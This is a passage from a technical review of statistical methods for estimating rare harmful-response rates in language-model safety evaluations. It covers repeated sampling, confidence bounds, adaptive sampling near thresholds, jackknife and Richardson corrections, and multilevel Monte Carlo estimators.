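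The second column estimates the success rate at $k=M$, which is not a fixed quantity because it rises with $M$ as long as some prompts have a harm probability between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, with no cut-off on unlikely tokens, a model gives every possible text some probability, so the success rate would approach 100% for all five models as $M$ grows.

Larger samples also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a prompt that never produced real harm would have a 63% chance of counting as a failure after 10,000 samples. Someone should read the flagged answers, at least for prompts with only one or two.

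### Why three answers can seem to be enough

*The Instability of Safety*, which Erik Larsen posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, seems to support much smaller samples. Larsen took 20 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 876 harmful prompts, five at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance, and Larsen treated the most common of each prompt's 20 labels as the truth. Three answers gave 95% agreement with that label, the figure cited earlier, and ten gave 97.8%.

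These figures make the smaller samples look somewhat more accurate than they are, because those samples came from the same 20 answers used as the ground truth. The revised paper also adjusts its advice for temperature, recommending one answer for greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when pooling temperatures.

The bigger issue is that a majority label gives almost no information about rare harm. The rarer the harm, the more often a small sample's majority matches the label, and the more often the sample misses the harm. For example, a prompt with $p(x)=0.01$ has the majority label "refusal". The majority of three answers will match that label 99.97% of the time, but 97% of the time none of the three will be harmful.

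### Repeated prompt testing

Accelerated prompt stress testing (APST) is named after the stress tests that engineers run on electronics. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied it to four models with 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark organised by type of risk. It sampled each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at temperature 0.5 and 20 times at temperature 0.8.

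With three answers per prompt, two of the models had nearly equal safety scores, 0.978 for Gemma 3N E4B and 0.989 for GPT-OSS-20B. With 100 answers, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. Broadwater takes this as evidence that shallow testing hides differences between models.

Applying the benchmark's scoring rule to the label rates from the 100-answer run gives Gemma a score of about 0.88, ten points below its three-answer score. Sampling more answers per prompt probably can't explain the gap on its own, because it reduces noise in an average over prompts without biasing it. The gap is also too large to be noise in 270 answers, so the scoring or judging presumably differed between the two runs.

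The comparison between models also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma's failure rate is 4.2 times that of GPT-OSS if only harmful content counts, 11.4 times if failures to refuse also count, and 2.5 times if incoherent text counts too.

In a later study, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts through two models, first with five answers per prompt and then, independently, with 150. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma, the share was 0.63% both times, while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. The theory predicts both patterns, but the stable averages conflict with the claim in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety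 via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, the conference paper on APST, that average failure rates rise with sampling depth.

### Upper limits from clean samples

A 95% upper limit for the worst-prompt rate has to be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments, but its average doesn't have to equal the true rate. The proof that no unbiased estimator exists therefore doesn't apply to it.

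Suppose we sample $M$ answers to one prompt and none is harmful. If each answer has probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of this is $(1-p)^M$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $\ln(20)/M \approx 3/M$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is therefore about $3/M$, or 0.0001 for 30,000 answers.

For a set of $N$ prompts, the chance that every answer is clean is

$$\prod_{i=1}^N(1-p_i)^M\ \le\ e^{-M\sum_i p_i}.$$

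When every answer is clean, the sum of the prompts' harm probabilities is thus at most $3/M$, and the largest cannot exceed the sum. If 1,000 prompts give 30,000 clean answers each, or 30 million in total, the evaluator can put the worst prompt's harm probability below 0.0001 without correcting for the number of prompts.

A stricter requirement is that the limits for all 1,000 prompts hold at once, regardless of the results for other prompts. Each limit may then be wrong with probability at most 0.05/1,000, so bounding every prompt below 0.0001 takes $\ln(20{,}000)/0.0001$, or about 99,000 clean answers per prompt. The evaluator needs this stricter requirement when some prompts produce harmful answers and the rest are to be declared safe. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have a harm probability of exactly 0.0001. With 30,000 answers each, about 50 prompts would produce only clean answers by chance,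 and an evaluator would be wrong to certify any of them as below 0.0001.

If some answers are harmful, the evaluator can compute an ordinary 95% upper limit for each prompt and report the largest. This is a valid limit for the worst-prompt rate, because it can be too low only if the worst prompt's own limit is too low. But it can be very loose. If 1,000 prompts each have a true rate of 0.01 and the evaluator samples 100 answers per prompt, the largest count is typically five, which gives a limit of 0.10.

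A lower limit does need the correction. In the same example, an ordinary lower limit for the prompt with five harmful answers would be 0.02, twice the true worst-prompt rate. Correcting for the 1,000 prompts lowers it to about 0.004.

All these limits apply to the rate of answers that the judge marks as harmful. When a person checked 200 answers from the study by Broadwater and Broadwater, the judge had caught 76% of the failures. If a judge catches 76% of the harmful answers to a given prompt, the limit on the rate of real harm rises from $3/M$ to about $3.9/M$. If the judge always misses some kind of harm, its marks provide no limit on how often that harm occurs.

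### Spending answers near the threshold

The exceedance share depends only on which side of the threshold $\tau$ each prompt is on. A prompt with 30 harmful answers in 100 is almost certainly above $\tau=0.05$, so more answers to it would be wasted. A prompt with six in 100 could easily be on either side.

Broadie and colleagues turn this into a rule. The evaluator starts with a few answers to every prompt and then computes an error margin for each,

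$$\frac{m_i\,|\hat p_i-\tau|}{\sigma_i},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of answers so far and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of a single answer. The next answer goes to the prompt with the smallest margin. The evaluator updates that margin and repeats the process until the budget runs out, then counts the prompts with $\hat p_i$ above $\tau$. The rule favours prompts for which one more answer is most likely to change the count.

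For harm rates, $m_i|\hat p_i-\tau|$ is the difference between the number of harmful answers and the number expected at the threshold. It is 1 for the prompt with six harmful answers in 100 and 25 for the prompt with 30. If the evaluator estimates $\sigma_i$ from the answers, a prompt with no harmful answers gets $\sigma_i=0$ and an infinite margin, so the evaluator never samples it again. Setting $\sigma_i$ to its value at the threshold, $\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}$, for every prompt avoids this.

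Their theory covers a simpler version, in which the evaluator samples each prompt until its margin passes a fixed limit. The running difference is then a random walk that stops at a set distance above or below zero. With that distance set to 5 and $\tau=0.05$, a prompt with a true rate of 0.3 needs about 20 answers, one with a rate of 0.01 needs about 125, and one exactly at the threshold needs more than 500.

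In the earlier Beta example, where the average harm probability is 1% and the true share of prompts above 0.05 is 0.0062, this rule uses about 137 answers per prompt on average. A rough calculation gives an average estimated share of 0.008. Sampling the same number of answers for every prompt, between 136 and 140, gives an average estimate between 0.013 and 0.022, depending on rounding.

Broadie and colleagues prove that the bias falls almost as fast as $1/M^2$ instead of $1/M$, where $M$ is now the average number of inner draws. The mean squared error falls almost as fast as $T^{-4/5}$ instead of $T^{-2/3}$, so halving the typical error takes a little under six times the budget instead of eight. Giles and Haji-Ali combine adaptive effort with multilevel sampling and bring this factor close to four, as for an ordinary average. The proof by Broadie and colleagues assumes that inner draws are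 normally distributed with a known spread. Yes-or-no verdicts on rare harm do not meet this assumption, so the exact rates may not carry over.

Any rule needs many samples to classify a prompt whose rate is very close to the threshold. *Sample complexity of partition identification using multi-armed bandits* (2018) treats threshold crossing in nested simulation and shows that keeping the error probability to at most $\delta$ requires at least $\ln(1/(2.4\delta))/C^*$ samples on average. For a single prompt, $C^*$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prompt's rate and the threshold, which measures how distinguishable they are. With $\tau=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, the minimum average is 86 samples for a prompt with $p(x)=0.01$, about 1,900 for one at 0.04 and about 200,000 for one at 0.049.

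### Choosing among prompts with the same record

Thousands of prompts have the same margin after five clean answers each. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked such prompts by their text. They trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of prompts, using only the five-answer results, and then used it to score prompts it had not seen.

Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had given five clean answers, 790 produced an unsafe answer among the later 150. The tenth of prompts that the classifier ranked highest contained 25.4% of these (201), compared with the 10% expected from a random tenth. For Gemma, the top tenth contained 18.7%. Much simpler rankings did nearly as well for Qwen. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures found 2.4 times as many as chance, compared with 2.5 times for the classifier.

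This is a good way to find failures, but three quarters of them still fall outside the top tenth. We also can't infer much about the other prompts from the failure rate in that tenth.

### Dropping prompts that cannot be the worst

An evaluator looking for the worst prompt can stop sampling prompts that are clearly not the worst. After each round, the evaluator computes lower and upper limits on the harm rate of each remaining prompt, drops any prompt whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit, and draws more answers to the rest. The limits must hold jointly across all prompts and rounds. The most similar work in finance is by Lesnevski and co-authors, cited by Broadie and colleagues, on the largest expected loss in a finite set of scenarios.

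Suppose 999 prompts have a harm probability of 0.01 and one has 0.2. After 400 answers to each prompt, the outlier has about 80 harmful answers and a lower confidence limit near 0.13, even with a 5% error probability split among 2,000 limits, two per prompt. The upper limits for the other prompts are rarely above 0.09, so all 999 can be dropped. Another 10,000 answers to the outlier then give its rate with a standard error of 0.004. The total is 410,000 answers, compared with ten million if every prompt had received 10,000.

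The saving disappears when all the prompts have similar rates, because no prompt's upper limit falls below the highest lower limit. Similar rates were also the hard case for the plug-in maximum, but they cause less trouble here. Prompts that are hard to tell apart have nearly the same harm probability, so fresh answers to any of them give nearly the right worst-prompt rate.

### Coins with unknown bias

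*Uncertainty about Uncertainty* (Lee and Valiant, 2021) studies a simpler version of the exceedance problem. A population contains "positive" coins that land heads with probability at least $\tfrac12+\Delta$ and "negative" coins that land heads with probability at most $\tfrac12-\Delta$. The task is to estimate the share $\rho$ of positive coins to within $\epsilon$, without knowing any coin's exact bias.

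The best adaptive method needs on the order of $\rho/(\epsilon^2\Delta^2)$ flips for a fixed level of confidence. Any method that fixes the number of flips per coin in advance needs more flips, by a factor of order $\ln(1/\rho)$, provided $\rho$ is at least $\epsilon^2$. For $\rho=0.006$, that logarithm is about 5.

Their simplest algorithm, for coins with $\Delta$ of at least $\tfrac14$, stops flipping a coin and records a zero as soon as at least half its flips are tails. Most negative coins drop out after a few flips. But some positive coins also get enough early tails to drop out, so counting the coins that remain would underestimate $\rho$.

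The correction comes from the ballot theorem. If a coin gives $k$ heads in $n$ flips, heads stay strictly ahead throughout in a share $(2k-n)/n$ of the possible orders, whatever the coin's bias. The algorithm therefore counts each survivor as $n/(2k-n)$ coins, up to four. With 15 heads in 20 flips, half of the orders survive, so each survivor counts as two coins.

The method needs a gap around one half where no harm probabilities fall. Such a gap might exist when some attacks nearly always work and the rest nearly always fail, but harm probabilities rarely divide this way. A population like the Beta example has no gap because its rates thin out gradually.

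### How adaptive stopping biases the final estimate

Even for a single prompt, $\hat p(x)$ can lose its unbiasedness when the answers determine how many more to draw. Suppose an evaluator samples until the first harmful answer and reports one divided by the number of attempts. The average of this estimate is

$$\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p},$$

which is 0.047 when $p=0.01$, almost five times too high. A different formula fixes this: if the evaluator stops at the $r$-th harmful answer, with $r$ at least 2, and that takes $K$ attempts, then $(r-1)/(K-1)$ is unbiased.

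Dropping safe-looking prompts has the opposite effect. Suppose the evaluator draws 100 answers, stops if all are clean, and otherwise draws 900 more and pools all 1,000. For a prompt with $p=0.01$, the final estimate averages 0.0067, a third too low. This happens because the extra answers dilute an unusually high harm count in the first 100, but an estimate of zero is never corrected because sampling stops.

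Adaptive rules can therefore improve the estimate of the exceedance share while making estimates of individual rates less accurate. The rule of Broadie and colleagues only has to place each prompt on the correct side of $\tau$. An evaluator who also wants to publish rates for particular prompts should measure them with a predetermined number of fresh answers after the adaptive stage. Ordinary confidence intervals are then valid, but they wouldn't be if the evaluator checked them after every answer and stopped when they looked good.

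### The objection from cost

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that measuring an event with probability near 0.00001 takes around a million answers for a single prompt. Only ten of those answers would be harmful on average, so the relative standard error would still be about 32%. Angell and colleagues call repeated sampling computationally infeasible at scale. They instead use importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results. This requires access to the model's weights.

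Sampling costs less than this suggests for small models and short answers. Broadwater estimates about $0.95 for 225 prompts with 50 answers each, including the judge, or roughly $84 per million answers. At that price, 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests would cost about $260 per model. Bounding the harm rate below 0.0001 for each of 1,000 prompts would take 30 million answers, none of them harmful, and cost about $2,500.

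The $2,500 estimate assumes about 1,800 tokens (text fragments) per answer, including judging. At the same price per token, an agent that used a million tokens per task would raise the cost to about $1.4 million. The strongest models also cost more per token than the small ones in that study.

Sampling some prompts more than others reduces the total number of samples needed when prompts differ in harm probability, and dynamic sampling applies a similar idea to success rates at large $k$. It helps much less when nearly every prompt is clean, because no prompt stands out and each still needs about $3/q$ clean answers before the evaluator can put its harm probability below $q$. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read complete answers, and who assumes nothing about how prompts resemble one another, cannot avoid this requirement.

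## The case for correcting the bias with few answers per prompt

Direct sampling reduces the bias by drawing more answers to the prompts that matter. The alternative keeps the number of answers per prompt, $M$, small, uses the budget on many different prompts, and changes the formula so that the errors cancel on average. This works exactly for some risk figures, with as few as two answers per prompt, but only approximately for thresholds, where the savings appear only at very large budgets.

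### Figures with an exact correction

With $M$ yes-or-no answers to a prompt, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $M$. A function $f(p)$ that is not such a polynomial therefore has no unbiased estimator, and the maximum has none for the same reason.

Every polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $M$ has an unbiased estimate based on $M$ answers. Any $j$ of the answers are all harmful with probability $p^j$, so the share of groups of $j$ answers that are entirely harmful is an unbiased estimate of $p^j$. If $h$ of the $M$ answers are harmful, this share is $\binom hj/\binom Mj$. Multiplying each of these estimates by its coefficient in the polynomial and adding the results gives an unbiased estimate of the polynomial.

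The success rate at $k$ is the average of $1-(1-p)^k$, a polynomial of degree $k$. Any $k$ of the answers are all clean with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the share of groups of $k$ that are entirely clean is $\binom{M-h}{k}/\binom Mk$. The unbiased estimate for one prompt is therefore

$$1-\binom{M-h}{k}\bigg/\binom Mk .$$

For $M=k$ this estimate is 1 if any answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Extra answers reduce its variance. With $k=100$ and $M=200$, a prompt with one harmful answer gets an estimate of 0.5, because half of all groups of 100 contain that answer. If $p=0.01$, the variance of this estimate is 0.088. Splitting the 200 answers into two batches of 100 and averaging the results would give a variance of 0.116.

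The formula requires $M\ge k$, and no other formula can avoid this because of the degree of the polynomial. An evaluator with 100 answers per prompt cannot estimate the success rate at 10,000 attempts without bias unless they assume something about how harm probabilities are distributed.

The exceedance share is the average of a step function, which is not a polynomial, so it has no exact correction for any fixed $M$. The evaluator can instead estimate the share of prompts that would give at least six harmful answers in 100 fresh attempts. This share is the average of a polynomial of degree 100, and counting such prompts estimates it without bias. In the earlier example where harm probabilities follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, it is 0.0149, while the share of prompts with $p(x)$ above 0.05 is 0.0062. The count is a biased estimate of the second figure, but the first may be just as useful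 for deciding whether a model is safe enough.

### How many answers an exact correction needs

In the earlier example with evenly spread harm probabilities and a budget of a million answers, the best plug-in design estimates $\mathbb{E}\,p^2$ with a typical error of 0.0034. Drawing two answers to each of 500,000 prompts and counting the prompts for which both are harmful reduces the error to 0.0007. The plug-in estimate would need about 130 million answers to be as accurate.

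Two answers per prompt is the best choice in this example but can be a poor one when harm is rare. In the Beta example, $\mathbb{E}\,p^2$ is 0.000198, so only about 99 of the 500,000 prompts would give two harmful answers, and the relative error would be 10%. The best plug-in design, with about 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, does slightly better than the exact correction, with a relative error of about 9%.

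The evaluator can do much better by drawing more answers per prompt and using every pair of them, which gives the estimate $h(h-1)/(M(M-1))$. Doubling $M$ doubles the number of answers but roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The best design for the Beta example uses about 46 answers to each of 21,700 prompts and has a relative error of 3.2%. The evaluator still has to choose $M$ when the formula is unbiased, and the best $M$ tends to be larger when the harm is rarer.

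### Cancelling the leading term

For a smooth formula that is not a polynomial of low enough degree, the evaluator can remove most of the bias by combining plug-in estimates from two sample sizes. Suppose the bias with $M$ answers is $b/M+c/M^2$, plus smaller terms. With half as many answers it is $2b/M+4c/M^2$. Doubling the first estimate and subtracting the second leaves

$$2\left(\frac bM+\frac c{M^2}\right)-\left(\frac{2b}M+\frac{4c}{M^2}\right)=-\frac{2c}{M^2}.$$

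The evaluator does not need to know $b$. Numerical analysts call this Richardson extrapolation, and statisticians call the version that reuses parts of one sample the jackknife. In practice, the evaluator splits the $M$ answers to each prompt into two halves, computes the plug-in estimate from each half, averages these two and subtracts the result from twice the full-sample estimate. For $f(p)=p^2$, if the harm rates in the two halves are $a_1$ and $a_2$, the result is

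$$2\left(\frac{a_1+a_2}2\right)^2-\frac{a_1^2+a_2^2}2=a_1a_2,$$

which is exactly unbiased.

For other smooth formulas some bias remains, but it falls as $1/M^2$, so the best $M$ grows only as $T^{1/5}$. Halving the typical error then takes a little under six times the budget instead of eight.

Correcting the bias increases the variance of the estimate. Adding a third sample size, $M/4$, also cancels the $1/M^2$ term in the bias. Suppose an evaluator wants the success rate at 200 attempts but has only 100 answers per prompt. If every prompt has $p=0.01$, the true rate is 0.866.

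| Sample sizes combined | Weights | Average estimate | Variance for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (plug-in) | 1 | 0.581 | 0.20 |
| 100 and 50 | 2, −1 | 0.772 | 0.36 |
| 100, 50 and 25 | 8/3, −2, 1/3 | 0.844 | 0.47 |

The corrected value for a single prompt can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With one harmful answer in 100, combining the estimates from two sample sizes gives 1.24. This doesn't matter in an average over many prompts, but nobody should report such a value for a particular prompt, and capping it at 1 would bring back some of the bias.

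The table also shows the limits of the correction. Drawing 200 answers for one prompt gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 0.12. Drawing 100 answers for each of two prompts takes the same total number of answers, but averaging their corrected estimates gives a variance of 0.18 and leaves some bias. At least in this example, an evaluator who can draw $k$ answers per prompt should do so rather than extrapolate.

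### Why the two sample sizes must be far apart

The textbook jackknife leaves out one answer at a time, so it combines estimates from sample sizes $M$ and $M-1$. The weights that cancel the $1/M$ term are then $M$ and $-(M-1)$, which magnify small differences between the two estimates. For yes-or-no data, Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) prove in *Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series* that for some functions the variance of the leave-one-out version is at least $M^2/e$, and that its bias can grow with $M$. If the two sample sizes keep a fixed ratio, as $M$ and $M/2$ do, the weights stay bounded. The bias then falls as $1/M^2$ for every $p$ if the function has a bounded fourth derivative.

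The exceedance share shows how badly the leave-one-out version can fail. As before, a prompt with six harmful answers in 120 falls just short of counting as above a threshold of 0.05. Leaving out any of its 114 clean answers puts it above the threshold, while leaving out a harmful one does not. The jackknife value for this prompt is

$$120\times0-119\times\frac{114}{120}\approx-113,$$

when the right answer is 0 or 1. In the Beta example, the corrected share averages −1.33, although the plug-in share at $M=120$ averages 0.0137 and the truth is 0.0062.

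When each prompt's answers are split into halves, the value for a prompt can only be −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5. At $M=120$, the corrected share averages 0.0083, much closer to the truth than the plug-in figure. At $M=1{,}000$, the estimate is 16% too high before extrapolation and within half a percent of the truth after it.

But at $M=100$ the same method gives −0.0065 because of rounding. The threshold corresponds to 2.5 harmful answers out of 50 and 5 out of 100, so a prompt needs three harmful answers to exceed it in the first case and six in the second. Both cutoffs are 6%, but the first is half an answer above the threshold and the second is a whole answer above it, so the rounding errors do not cancel. They cancel when $\tau M/2$ is a whole number, as it is for $M=120$ and $M=1{,}000$, so an evaluator who extrapolates a threshold estimate should choose such an $M$.

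Extrapolation also assumes that the bias falls as $1/M$, but the bias of the worst-prompt rate falls more slowly, at least when many prompts have similar rates. For a thousand prompts with $p=0.01$, the largest estimated rate averages 0.055 with 100 answers per prompt and 0.079 with 50. Extrapolating from these gives an average of 0.030, still three times the true rate. Different weights could cancel a $1/\sqrt M$ term, but they would be wrong for a set with one clear outlier, where there is almost no bias to remove.

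Formulas that become infinitely steep at $p=0$ are another exception. For $p\ln(1/p)$, which appears in the definition of entropy, the $1/M^2$ term of the bias contains a factor $1/p$ and becomes larger than the $1/M$ term once $Mp$ is below about one sixth. Jiao and colleagues prove that combining any fixed number of well-spaced sample sizes leaves the largest bias over all $p$ at order $1/M$. They also show that repeated correction with the bootstrap, which estimates the bias by resampling from the recorded answers, has the same bias properties as combining well-spaced sample sizes. Repeating the bootstrap correction endlessly can make both bias and variance diverge.

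### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Extrapolation uses the same number of answers for every prompt. Multilevel Monte Carlo instead samples a few answers for most prompts and many answers for a small number of prompts, then uses the second group to estimate how far off the first group's result is.

Let $Y_\ell$ be the plug-in value for a random prompt with $M_\ell=2^\ell M_0$ answers. The average at the highest level $L$ can be written as a telescoping sum:

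$$\mathbb{E}\,Y_L=\mathbb{E}\,Y_0+\sum_{\ell=1}^L\mathbb{E}\,(Y_\ell-Y_{\ell-1}).$$

The evaluator estimates each term from a separate set of prompts. The first term needs many prompts because harm probabilities vary between prompts, but only $M_0$ answers to each. Each later term is a correction. To compute it, the evaluator takes $M_\ell$ answers to a prompt, applies the formula to all of them, and subtracts the average of the formula applied to each half. This is called antithetic sampling because when one half has a higher harm rate than the full sample, the other has a lower one, and the errors largely cancel.

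For a smooth formula, the correction for one prompt is about $-\tfrac18f''(p)(a_1-a_2)^2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are again the rates in the two halves. The gap $a_1-a_2$ is of order $1/\sqrt{M_\ell}$, so the correction is of order $1/M_\ell$ and its variance is of order $1/M_\ell^2$. With evenly spread harm probabilities and $f(p)=p^2$, the correction at 20 answers has a variance of about 0.00018, roughly 500 times smaller than the variance of $p^2$ across prompts. (This formula does not need multilevel sampling, but it makes the variances easy to check.)

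The best number of prompts at each level is proportional to the square root of the ratio of its variance to its number of answers per prompt. Each level therefore gets about 2.8 times fewer prompts than the level below, and fewer answers in total. The highest levels remove almost all of the bias while using a small share of the answers. Reaching a typical error of $\varepsilon$ then takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ answers, as for an ordinary average, while the plug-in estimate needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

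This result extends beyond smooth formulas and normally distributed noise. Giles and Haji-Ali credit Bujok and co-authors with proving it for yes-or-no inner draws and piecewise linear formulas, again with computation of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ using antithetic sampling. The average harm rate over the worst few percent of prompts depends on a formula of this kind, $\max(p-\tau,0)$, so it is a good candidate for the method.

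### Multilevel estimates of a threshold share

A threshold removes much of the advantage. For prompts within about $1/\sqrt{M_\ell}$ of $\tau$, the estimates from the two halves of the answers can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The share of such prompts falls as $1/\sqrt{M_\ell}$, but each one contributes a correction of $1/2$, however large $M_\ell$ is. The variance of the corrections therefore falls only as $1/\sqrt{M_\ell}$, while the number of answers per prompt doubles at each level, so the higher levels use most of the budget.

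Giles and Haji-Ali prove that with a fixed number of inner draws at each level, the total computation is of order $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$. An adaptive version reduces this to $\varepsilon^{-2}|\ln\varepsilon|^2$. At level $\ell$, it gives each outer draw between $2^\ell M_0$ and $4^\ell M_0$ inner draws, with the most for those closest to the threshold. It keeps doubling the number of inner draws until the estimated distance from the threshold is large enough relative to the noise, or the upper limit is reached. It then discards those draws and computes the correction from fresh ones, which avoids the bias from using the same answers both to decide when to stop and to compute the correction. The discarded draws number less than twice those used for the correction.

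These rates describe how computation grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but the constant factors matter at least as much. Giles and Haji-Ali point out that starting at too low a level wastes computation. When computation doubles at each level, the variance of the first correction should be less than one eleventh of the variance of the quantity itself. In their financial test problem, where the true probability was 0.025, the non-adaptive method did best when it started with 4,096 inner draws per outer draw.

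The Beta example gives a similar number. At $\tau=0.05$, the variance of the antithetic correction is roughly $0.056/\sqrt{M_\ell}$, and the variance of the threshold indicator is 0.0062. The first correction is small enough only at about 11,000 answers per prompt, so the lowest level would need more than 5,000. A million answers would cover fewer than 200 prompts at that level, and about one of those prompts would be above the threshold. The ordinary plug-in design, with 820 answers to each of 1,220 prompts, would use that budget better.

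The proof for the adaptive version also assumes that the inner noise, divided by its standard deviation, has a moment of some order above 2 with the same bound for every outer draw. Rare harm violates this assumption. For a yes-or-no answer, the fourth moment of this scaled noise is about $1/p$, which is 10,000 at $p=0.0001$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. This may not matter much in practice when $\tau$ is large, because prompts with $p(x)$ near zero are then easy to classify, but it matters more when $\tau$ is small, because prompts close to the threshold then have very skewed noise.

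### Choosing the number of answers at random

A multilevel estimate with a highest level $L$ still has the bias of a plug-in estimate with $M_L$ answers. Randomising the level removes even that. For each prompt, the evaluator picks a level $\lambda$ at random, with probability $q_\ell$ of picking level $\ell$, computes only that level's correction $\Delta_\lambda$, and divides it by $q_\lambda$. (At level 0, $\Delta_0$ is just the plug-in value.) The average is

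$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\Delta_\lambda}{q_\lambda}\right]=\sum_{\ell=0}^\infty q_\ell\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_\ell}{q_\ell}=\sum_{\ell=0}^\infty\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_\ell=\mathbb{E}f(p(x)).$$

Rhee and Glynn, and Blanchet and Glynn, developed this idea in 2015 papers. It is consistent with the polynomial rule because that rule applies to a fixed number of answers, and here the number has no upper limit.

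The probabilities $q_\ell$ are difficult to choose. The average number of answers is finite only if $\sum q_\ell 2^\ell$ is finite, so $q_\ell$ must fall faster than $1/M_\ell$. The variance is finite only if $\sum\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_\ell^2/q_\ell$ is finite, so $q_\ell$ must fall more slowly than the average squared correction. $q_\ell$ can meet both conditions only when the average squared correction falls faster than $1/M_\ell$.

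| Risk figure | Average squared correction | Finite variance and finite average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a smooth formula | $M_\ell^{-2}$ | Possible |
| Average of a formula with a corner, few prompts near it | $M_\ell^{-3/2}$ | Possible |
| Largest rate, with two or more prompts tied for it | $M_\ell^{-1}$ | Impossible |
| Share above a threshold | $M_\ell^{-1/2}$ | Impossible |

For a smooth formula, $q_\ell$ can be proportional to $2^{-1.5\ell}$. If level 0 uses two answers, each prompt then gets only 4.4 answers on average. About one prompt in 11,600 gets 1,024 or more, and the estimate multiplies a correction based on exactly 1,024 answers by about 18,000.

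The third row means that an unbiased estimate of the worst-prompt rate exists if the number of answers can be random. But when several prompts share the highest rate, which is when the plug-in maximum is most biased, the unbiased estimate is unusable because either its expected number of answers or its variance is infinite.

*Optimal Quantum Speedups for Repeatedly Nested Expectation Estimation* (Sun, Wang and Blanchet, 2026) restates the guarantee that Syed and Wang proved for formulas that are only Lipschitz. The estimate is unbiased and takes a bounded expected amount of computation, but the theorem bounds only its moments of order below 2, so the variance may be infinite. In *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization*, Şen, Hu and Kuhn (2026) call such estimates numerically unstable and set a highest level, which brings back a small bias that shrinks exponentially as that level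 rises. Their method takes computation of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for smooth formulas, and more by a factor of a power of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for Lipschitz ones, even with several layers of nesting. For an evaluation that simulates users within conversations within scenarios, this would be a large improvement over plug-in estimates, which need steeply more computation with every layer.

### Recent improvements and what they assume

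Boumezoued and colleagues prove that antithetic sampling reduces the variance of the corrections for any formula, including a threshold. The reduction equals half the average variance that the inner noise adds to the coarser estimate. In their life-insurance test, where the true tail probability was 0.5%, antithetic sampling cut the variance of each correction roughly in half.

They also combine multilevel sampling with Richardson extrapolation by weighting the corrections, and choose the number of levels and draws by numerical optimisation. At the highest precision tested, this was three to four times as efficient as the plug-in estimate. Multilevel sampling without the weights gave no gain. With a budget of 500 million draws, the optimised design used three levels, with 10, 20 and 40 inner draws, and had a typical error of 0.000046. When each outer draw took as many resources as 100 inner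 draws, the best design had two levels, starting at 43 inner draws, and the error rose to 0.000073. An evaluator who pays experts to write prompts should expect a similar shift towards fewer levels and more answers per prompt.

Their optimiser chose the plain plug-in estimate below about ten million draws. Safety evaluations may need many more draws before the correction improves on that estimate. The leading bias constant was 0.025 in the insurance test and about 1.3 in the Beta example, although the tail probabilities are similar. If inner noise affects the two problems in the same way, the Beta example needs roughly 30 to 50 times as many answers per prompt for the same accuracy, and the correction becomes worthwhile only at hundreds of millions of answers. Angell and colleagues drew about three million answers per model in one of the larger studies of repeated sampling.

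Xu and Wang prove that, for a threshold, preintegration makes the variance of the corrections fall as $1/M_\ell$ instead of $1/\sqrt{M_\ell}$. The total computation is then of order $\varepsilon^{-2}(\ln\varepsilon)^2$ without adaptive sampling. In their experiments, also replacing random draws with evenly spaced points made the variance fall as fast as $M_\ell^{-3/2}$. But the method needs an outer variable with a known, continuous distribution, such as a share price, and the inner average must rise or fall steadily with it. A written prompt has no such variable. An evaluator might create one by varying a numerical setting such as the temperature, but harm rates would have to rise or fall steadily with it.

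Kernel quadrature requires even more structure. It replaces simple averages with weighted ones and computes the weights from a kernel, a function that describes how similar the results at two points should be. Chen and colleagues use it for both the inner and the outer average. They estimate that reaching a typical error of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 draws with multilevel sampling, but only a few hundred or a few thousand with their method when the functions are smooth and have few inputs. The method also requires a formula for the kernel's average over each distribution, or a way to convert the draws into draws from a simpler distribution.

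A judge's verdict on a sampled answer does not obviously meet any of these conditions. The verdict jumps between 0 and 1, changing one word can reverse it, and an answer of several hundred words has far too many inputs. The outer average is more promising if similar prompts have similar harm probabilities, but the evaluator would have to test that assumption.

### When most corrections are zero

All methods in this section estimate the bias from differences between answers to the same prompt. If every answer to a prompt is clean, both halves have a rate of zero, and the correction is zero. When harm is rare, this happens for nearly every prompt.

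Suppose every prompt has $p=0.0001$, so $\mathbb{E}\,p^2$ is one in 100 million. With two answers to each of 500,000 prompts, the chance that any prompt gives two harmful answers is only 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of runs, the estimate and its standard error are both zero. The estimator is unbiased because the remaining runs give estimates at least 200 times too high.

Using all pairs from 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts gives a far smaller relative error, about 49%. The plug-in estimate from the same answers averages 11 times the true value, so the correction is clearly worth making here, but this design uses 500 times as many answers per prompt as the two-answer design.

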